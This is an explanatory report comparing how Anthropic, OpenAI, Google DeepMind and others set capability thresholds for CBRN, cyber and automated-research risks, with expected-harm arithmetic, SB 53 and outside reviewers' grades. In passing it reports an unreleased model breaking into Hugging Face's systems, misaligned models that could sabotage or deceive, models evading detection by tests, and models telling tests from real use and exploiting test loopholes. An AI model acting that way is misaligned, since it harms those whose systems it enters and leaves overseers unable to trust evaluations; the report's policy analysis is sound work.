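# Setting equally strict capability thresholds for CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks from AI

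## What a capability threshold does and what "equally strict" can mean

Many of the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, publish safety frameworks. These documents set out which severe harms the company watches for and what it will do as its models come closer to enabling them. Most contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and nine of them had capability thresholds, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

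Developers usually write a separate threshold for each kind of harm, or domain. The usual domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomous AI, which includes AI that automates AI research. Anterola and colleagues say companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and published little justification for them. A company could therefore be far more cautious about one domain than another without having decided to be.

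### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, to whom and by what route. For example, a person with an undergraduate education in biology might want to start an epidemic. The developer then identifies an ability that would make that route easier. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an explainer from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Next, the developer chooses a test for the ability, perhaps a set of laboratory questions with a pass mark. Finally, the developer states what it will do if a model passes, such as filter the model's answers, vet customers, tighten security around the model, or not release it.

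OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its framework had a cyber threshold called High, for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. In one test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts. Models released two months earlier had never completed it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards to the release, started a Trusted Access program and published the results. Anterola and colleagues call this a functioning commitment, because OpenAI had stated the trigger in advance and documented what followed.

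In this chain, the capability stands in for the harm and the test result stands in for the capability, but neither is an exact substitute. A model can have a dangerous ability that few attackers care to use, and a model can fail a test only because the testers gave it too little computing time. On the network attack above, success kept rising as testers let the models run longer. Two thresholds can look the same at one step in the chain and differ a good deal at another.

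A threshold is stricter if it allows less expected harm before safeguards apply. Strictness doesn't measure the quality of the safeguards, since a company's filters can be weak or excellent whether the threshold triggers them early or late. The expected harm that remains once safeguards apply is the residual risk.

The domains also pose different kinds of risk. In cyber and CBRN, the usual fear is misuse, where a model helps a person who wants to do harm. Automated AI research has no such attacker and no particular victim. Anterola and colleagues treat it as something that could worsen several other dangers, including loss of control over AI systems and concentration of power, and they base their proposed threshold for it on the speed of AI progress instead of an estimate of harm. A measure that works for the misuse domains may not apply to automated AI research.

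### Risk tolerance and expected harm

A capability threshold specifies an ability. A risk tolerance is the maximum likelihood and severity of harm that a company or a society will accept from an activity, such as "no more than one chance in a thousand per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people." It would be easy to check whether two domains had the same risk tolerance.

Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers have neither advantage, which makes limits on risk hard to apply. Training compute is much easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a small model may be harmful and a large one benign. Capability thresholds are a compromise and have become the most common type. Their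 drawback is that the amount of harm each one corresponds to usually goes unstated.

A short formula recovers it. For any one route to harm, Anterola and colleagues write:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. Suppose criminals try 200 times a year to extort hospitals by locking their computers, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. Now suppose a new model attracts more criminals and makes them more effective, so there are 300 attempts a year and 4 percent succeed. The expected harm rises to $60 million a year. The model's contribution is the difference, $40 million a year. If there are several routes to harm, the analyst calculates this difference for each and adds up the results.

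Who can use the model also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the model's contribution by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 if any paying customer has access, less than 1 if only vetted customers do, and possibly more than 1 if the weights can be downloaded, because anyone who holds the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. If vetting cut exposure to a tenth, the hospital model would add $4 million a year instead of $40 million. A threshold based only on the model's ability would trigger at the same point in both cases.

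The result of the subtraction also depends on the baseline. Many frameworks count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already allow. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing each new model with earlier AI, instead of with a world without AI, can gradually normalize risks that nobody would have accepted at the outset. Suppose a threshold triggers when a model adds $20 million a year to the harm that existing models already enable. Four successive models could each add $10 million a year without triggering it, even though together they raised annual harm to $40 million above the level without AI.

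### Three meanings of "equally strict"

Wording is the easiest thing to compare. Two thresholds are equally strict in wording if they describe a similar degree of help to a similar kind of person, such as "significant help to a novice" in both. The developers' texts do resemble one another in places, but the same wording can leave a lot undefined. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that industry thresholds often fail to specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, which can change the outcome greatly.

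Even precise wording determines less about how strict a threshold is than it seems to. In an example with invented domains and numbers, sabotage of railway signals and deliberate spread of crop disease have the same threshold, which a model reaches if it doubles a novice's chance of success. This wording is more precise than that of most real thresholds.

| | Railway signals | Crop disease |
|---|---|---|
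| Attempts per year (N) | 1,000 | 2 |
| Chance of success (P), without and with the model | 1% and 2% | 1% and 2% |
| Harm per success (h) | $1 million | $50 billion |
| Expected harm the model adds per year | $10 million | $1 billion |

The thresholds have the same wording and the same uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do with the AI compared with a stated baseline without it. But the crop threshold allows a hundred times as much expected harm before any safeguard applies.

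The second possible meaning is equal expected harm, which is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a strict rule. Two thresholds are equally strict in this sense if a model exactly at either one, released in the same way and without added safeguards, would add the same expected harm per year. This standard is hard to meet. To lower the crop threshold to $10 million, the developer would have to trigger it when a novice's chance of success rose from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, a change that would take millions of trials to detect. If the developer instead raised the railway threshold to $1 billion to match the crop threshold, it would never trigger, because even a model that made all 1,000 attempts a year succeed would add only $990 million.

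Comparing harm also requires a common unit. Anterola and colleagues count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, and converting one to the other means putting a monetary value on a life.

The third meaning includes the cost of safeguards. Suppose the developer manages to get both thresholds to trigger at $10 million of added harm a year. On the railway side, a filter that few legitimate users notice costs $1 million a year and removes $9 million of expected harm, or about 11 cents per dollar of harm removed. On the crop side, removing the same $9 million costs $18 million, or $2 per dollar, because the filter also turns away plant scientists with ordinary questions. The two thresholds trigger at the same level of harm, but the developer pays 18 times as much for the same protection on the crop side.

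Under a cost-based definition, thresholds are equally strict when removing one more dollar of harm costs the same in every domain. Economists call this the marginal cost of risk reduction. To equalize it, developers would tighten thresholds in domains where reducing risk is cheap and relax them where it is expensive. Whether developers should aim for equal harm or equal cost is a separate dispute, and in general no set of thresholds will achieve both.

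### The promises that raise the question

Thresholds have been the subject of a public pledge since 2024 and of a law since 2025, so their consistency matters to people outside the companies as well.

On May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government announced them as a world first in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they decided on them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They also committed not to develop or deploy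 a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds.

This wording is about risk tolerance. However, a closing note lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment setting. A company can therefore keep the promise by listing capabilities, without ever stating how much harm it considers intolerable. The text also doesn't require the intolerable level to be the same for biology as for cyberattacks. At the same summit, governments went a little further: 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

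California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, does contain numbers. The act, in the copy that AGORA publishes as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

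- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition applies the same two figures to all three items. Together they could be read as an exchange rate of $20 million per casualty ($1 billion divided by 50), though nothing in the act presents them that way. The definition is a less uniform standard than the shared figures suggest. It gives a severity but no probability, and "foreseeable and material" could cover a wide range of likelihoods. For weapons, it is enough that the model assists a person, but for cyberattacks the model must act without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who closely directed a model through a $2 billion attack would therefore appear to fall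 outside the definition. Automated AI research is not on the list.

The single-incident rule matters too, because N × P × h gives a yearly total. Two thousand attacks that cost $1 million each add up to $2 billion, but each is far below the statutory $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point for their cyber estimates, and warn that exceeding it over a year does not mean crossing SB 53's damage threshold.

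The act sets a stricter baseline than many company frameworks. It excludes risks from information only if that information is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI that includes frontier models. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already provides the information.

The act leaves developers to turn its definition into thresholds. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues note that a company faces penalties for breaking its own framework, but that there is no shared minimum it must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their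 own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 18, 2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. The recommendations also include a power to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. If legislators adopt them, the state will have to decide how strict to be in each domain, a choice that SB 53 leaves to the companies.

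## How the developers' thresholds compare across domains

Anthropic revises its thresholds often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, is the ninth version since 2023. OpenAI has been rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) since August 2026 because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

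OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and Critical if it poses a new kind of threat. Anthropic has no such scale and describes each threshold separately. The table below shortens both developers' wording. "Research only" means OpenAI studies a risk but has not set a threshold for it.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | One level for all CBRN weapons: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
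| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed | Critical: an expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model makes a biological threat without human help | No separate level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Research only | Part of the CBRN level |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: attacks on many well-defended systems without human help | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
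| Automated AI research | Model can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles because of automation | High: like giving each researcher a skilled engineer as assistant. Critical: fully automated research | One level for a substantial speed-up of AI progress, another for full automation of a research team |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Heavily used models that could plausibly carry it out | Research only | Exploratory levels |
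| Self-replication | None | Research only | None |

None of the three companies has an entry in every row of the table, and their gaps are in different rows. Even when two companies cover the same domain in similar words, they can make different assumptions about the attacker and the harm.

### The attacker and the baseline

The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons are the most similar in the table. Both concern help to people with roughly the same background. Anthropic gives the example of people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while OpenAI refers to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic looks for "significant" help and OpenAI for "meaningful" help, and neither quantifies the term.

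Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for novel weapons assume different users. Anthropic's assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if an expert could use it to develop something as dangerous as the agents in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control, which includes anthrax and smallpox. A model that made a good team as capable as a world-class one would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold, but whether it would cross OpenAI's depends on whether OpenAI counts a recent PhD graduate as an expert.

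OpenAI does not specify the attacker at either of its cyber levels. A model removes a bottleneck whether it greatly speeds up attacks by a small gang or by an intelligence agency. The expected harm could differ greatly between the two cases, because gangs far outnumber agencies and choose different targets.

The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, compares a world that has the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in 2022 and 2023, so their help counts as uplift under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

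Other things equal, a threshold is stricter when it measures a model against an earlier baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's chance of success is 1 percent with the tools of 2021, 2 percent with the best models of 2023 and 4 percent with a new model. The new model quadruples the chance relative to 2021 but only doubles it relative to 2023. A company that had decided to act when a model at least tripled the chance of success would act if it used the 2021 baseline, but not if it used the 2023 one.

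The two baselines are not directly comparable, though, because they belong to different biological thresholds. OpenAI's 2021 baseline applies to novices and known weapons, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline applies to well-funded teams and novel weapons. Neither company states a baseline year in its other biological threshold, so they never both give one for the same type of weapon.

OpenAI's baseline also differs by domain. For automated AI research, it is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. For cyber, the High threshold refers only to "existing" bottlenecks and gives no date, although OpenAI mentions the tools of 2021 when it explains how it chooses which domains to track. An undated baseline moves forward as attackers adopt new models, so on paper OpenAI protects its biological threshold against gradual normalization better than its cyber threshold.

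### The size of the harm

In all of its domains, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Treating these two thresholds as equivalent makes one casualty equal to very roughly $100 million, about five times the $20 million that follows from the figures in SB 53. OpenAI doesn't present its thresholds as putting a value on a life, and the estimate is imprecise because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" each cover a wide range.

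However, OpenAI's thresholds do not seem to depend much on this definition. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adopts a much lower cutoff, close to the one in SB 53. It then sorts models into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the High threshold of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. The cyber tiers are also nearly identical to the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds, except that Tier 2 names small organizations as the attackers who benefit.

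OpenAI uses the same description of a model's abilities for harms that start at about 50 deaths and for harms that start in the thousands. If it had derived the description from an amount of harm, lowering that amount from thousands of deaths to about 50 should have made the threshold stricter. OpenAI could argue that the same ability matters in both cases, because a novice's attack with a pathogen could kill fifty people or many thousands. It says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber and loss of control, but it gives no such estimates alongside the tiers, so readers cannot check whether this argument holds.

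Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the plain meaning of the word, for threats such as human extinction or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It gives a concrete measure only for novel weapons, which must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI mentions millions of deaths in describing the same risk, so the two companies' thresholds for the most severe biological threats are similar. Their thresholds for helping novices are harder to compare, because OpenAI's covers known threats in general, while Anthropic's covers only weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages." A model that helped a novice make a chemical weapon capable of killing a few dozen people might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

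Google DeepMind comes closest to setting thresholds at equal expected harm, at least in form. Its CBRN and cyber thresholds both refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, so they describe an outcome as well as an ability. The published wording does not define "severe" with a number, but if the company used the same number in both domains, the two thresholds would be equally strict by definition.

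Amazon and Microsoft follow the more common pattern of listing dangerous capabilities, but Meta and xAI define their thresholds differently. Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and reserves its highest level for models that would uniquely enable one of them. A dangerous model may therefore escape the highest level because a rival already offers something similar. Under xAI's 2025 framework, a model with its safeguards on should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This limit is the same for a weak model as for one whose answers could help someone build a weapon.

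### Domains without a threshold

The most visible gap in the table is Anthropic's missing cyber threshold, but the company does restrict cyber use of its models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models Anthropic offers to everyone have safeguards that block most cyber work, including some legitimate work. Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic has also given access to its Claude Mythos model to organizations that secure critical software.

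These safeguards may be stronger than those another company applies after a model formally crosses a capability threshold. But they are not evidence of how strict Anthropic's threshold is, because no stated capability level triggers them. Anthropic could relax them for its next model without violating or amending its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. SB 53 covers some cyberattacks, and Anthropic addresses that law in separate compliance documents.

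OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons out of its thresholds for another reason. It sets thresholds only for harms that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear and radiological weapons remain a subject of research. OpenAI says it cannot fully study the nuclear risk alone because much of the information needed to build a weapon is classified. It also says an attacker would need fissile material and specialized equipment, which a model cannot supply.

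The physical obstacles are a reason to think that the expected harm is low, whereas the secrecy only prevents OpenAI from assessing it. A company that requires a good test before it sets a threshold may leave out a domain where it knows least about the danger. OpenAI says it will strengthen safeguards in this area in consultation with the US government, but it has not set a fixed point at which it must do so.

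Anthropic's earlier policies had thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group, but its current table has rows only for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind still puts all four kinds of weapon under one threshold. In a comparison of companies, "CBRN" can therefore mean four kinds of weapon, two, or sometimes mostly biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but not at biology could reach a dangerous level of capability before OpenAI's tests showed it.

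### What "autonomy" covers

In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category and kept thresholds for only one part, AI self-improvement, which is its name for AI that speeds up AI research. It moved two other risks to the research list: a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and its ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

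Anthropic also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint prompts further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said that replication abilities at the level it had first considered did not call for the stricter safeguards. The current table has no row for the checkpoint.

Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is at least moderately able to act on its own and to deceive, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

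This threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. That change alone would not cross any of the other thresholds in the table. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses similar risks in its loss-of-control tiers, where a Tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of test. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

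All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research that combine abilities with outcomes. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. On a plain reading, progress would reach Anthropic's doubling well before OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, although the two companies measure progress differently.

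OpenAI also has a High level, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This level describes help with everyday work, and a model could reach it before meeting either of Anthropic's conditions. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic is stricter here therefore depends on which OpenAI level is compared and on what OpenAI must do when a model reaches it.

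### What a crossing requires

OpenAI's High level has different consequences in each domain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists them.

| Required at High | Biological and chemical | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Before external release | For external release | Not listed |
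| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Not listed | For large-scale internal use | Not listed |

Some of the differences follow from the kind of risk. A novice who uses a model to help make a pathogen is an outside user, so OpenAI needs the safeguards when it releases the model. A model that is good at hacking could also break out of OpenAI's own controls, so OpenAI wants protection before it uses the model widely inside the company. Oddly, the only specific requirement for self-improvement is better security, even though the danger arises mostly inside the company. OpenAI describes the self-improvement level as an early milestone by which it should have made progress on larger investments in safety.

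At Critical, OpenAI sets the same, much stricter requirement in every domain. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out that standard when it published the framework. The length of the halt therefore depends on when OpenAI finishes writing the standard, and OpenAI does not specify in the framework how low the remaining risk must be.

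On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act on its own. By acting before it was sure, OpenAI applied the threshold more strictly than its wording requires.

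OpenAI followed with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI did this partly because of Astra and partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

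In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It then released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview*. The threshold slowed work and cost money, but the result was a partial pause followed by a general release, which is milder than most people would expect from the words "halt further development." Outsiders have no earlier definition of the Critical standard to check the safeguards against.

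When a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable, before external release. For its automated-research thresholds, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use and recommends tighter protection of model weights than for CBRN or cyber.

Anthropic requires specific safeguards for some thresholds and an argument for others. When a model can help novices with known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections, including filters on the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For models that could commit sabotage, it plans to describe their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk in a report it publishes every three to six months.

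The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument in a chain of eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of a still unknown kind is very unlikely. How strict such a requirement is depends on who judges the argument. One advantage of this approach is that Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, which is the quantity a risk tolerance would limit and which a list of mandatory filters would not reveal.

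### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic's first policy contained a stronger promise. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

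Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It therefore says of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The argument has some force, but it also means that anyone who reads the column of industry recommendations in Anthropic's table as the company's own commitments will think those commitments are stricter than they are.

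The gap between what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry is wider for novel chemical and biological weapons, the more dangerous category, than for known ones. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation continuously, though it does not guarantee this. For novel ones, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats. The industry recommendation is more demanding, since even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards or exploit stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security near level 4 of the five that RAND, a research organization, has defined for protecting model weights. It does not say that it expects to meet this recommendation alone.

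The gap is also wide for automated AI research. By itself, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development;
- test its models systematically for misalignment;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its established bug bounty programs;
- publish risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

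Among other things, the recommendation for the industry adds protection against users backed by the most capable states, and controls that would stop even the company's chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two circumstances, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic would delay until it matched their overall reduction of risk. Both promises apply only to models past the automated-research threshold, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger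 them, although Anthropic says that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

Anthropic can go ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, but it must explain the comparison in its risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the automated-research threshold on the basis of the models it expects to build, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. The company said it was evaluating the implications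 and would report further.

OpenAI's text would require a halt if AI research became fully automated. Anthropic's threshold can apply sooner, as it did here, but it leads to plans and reports, with no automatic stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a firmer limit set by law. The law would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

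## What outside reviewers found

Several outside groups have graded or compared AI companies' safety frameworks. They complain that thresholds are too vague to check, that companies set different thresholds for the same danger, and that a single company may be stricter in one domain than in another. There is plenty of evidence that thresholds are vague and a fair amount that they differ between companies, but none of the groups set out to measure differences between domains.

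### How the reviewers graded

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, if it did not mention the practice, to 100 percent. The median overall score was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

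One of the review's four parts covers risk tolerances and thresholds. Even a company that matched the best of its peers on every item in that part would have scored only 39 percent, the lowest of the four parts. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can copy good governance from older industries, but that good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts then gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, and decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence.

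| Company | Stelling and colleagues, all criteria | Stelling and colleagues, tolerances and thresholds | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D | 0.65 |

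The two reviews rank the companies in almost the same order, but neither ranking shows whose thresholds are strictest. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each framework contains a commitment, without judging its quality. They point out that a company could score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. Their scores are also somewhat dated, because Anthropic has rewritten its policy since they graded version 2.2. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 percent.

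### Vague thresholds

Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on risk tolerance, and the highest score was Meta's 22 percent. Most companies described the harms they wanted to prevent, some in detail. But none combined the severity of a harm with a probability or documented how it had chosen the level of risk to accept.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which gives figures for both deaths and dollars, is more specific than most. It still earned only 10 percent on the criterion for specifying a probability, because OpenAI doesn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. A company willing to run a one-in-ten chance of thousands of deaths every year could use the same definition as a company that would accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

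Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantifying their thresholds. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift," with no amount specified. The Future of Life Institute also found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, and noted that earlier editions of its index had found the same.

Some thresholds have become vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates." The company also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one without them, and removed specific examples from its CBRN threshold. Version 3.0 also began describing CBRN and cyber in the same terms, which makes the thresholds look more equal, but the loss of detail makes it harder to check whether they are.

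xAI's revision is more troubling. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues allow that a company may revise a threshold because it has learned that the old one was badly chosen. But xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for their changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause on its own.

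Numerical thresholds would not be enough on their own, because they can be lenient or have no consequences. xAI's final framework still has more of them than most, but the Future of Life Institute gave it a D, partly because no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is more critical. Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. They argue that companies write as if they knew what their models can do, when they have only test results, which can miss an ability. For instance, they think Google DeepMind should describe what it will do with "models we assess as reaching" a threshold, rather than models that reach it.

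The reviewers want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it creates, how reliable its safeguards are and how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, along with the residual risk it is willing to accept. They acknowledge that these numbers may be guesses, but argue that outsiders can challenge them only if they are published.

The companies have replaced all five of those frameworks. The three writers also start from the view that an extinction-level disaster is very likely, though their argument doesn't depend on it. Later reviews still support the main parts of that argument. Stelling and colleagues found no probability-weighted tolerance in any of the twelve frameworks they reviewed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit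 loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

### Differences between companies

Companies disagree even about how much harm counts as catastrophic, according to definitions collected by the Future of Life Institute. xAI's definition starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which is separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, uses more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. The figures in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are far higher. The definitions also imply different dollar equivalents for one death, about $10 million for xAI and very roughly $100 million for OpenAI.

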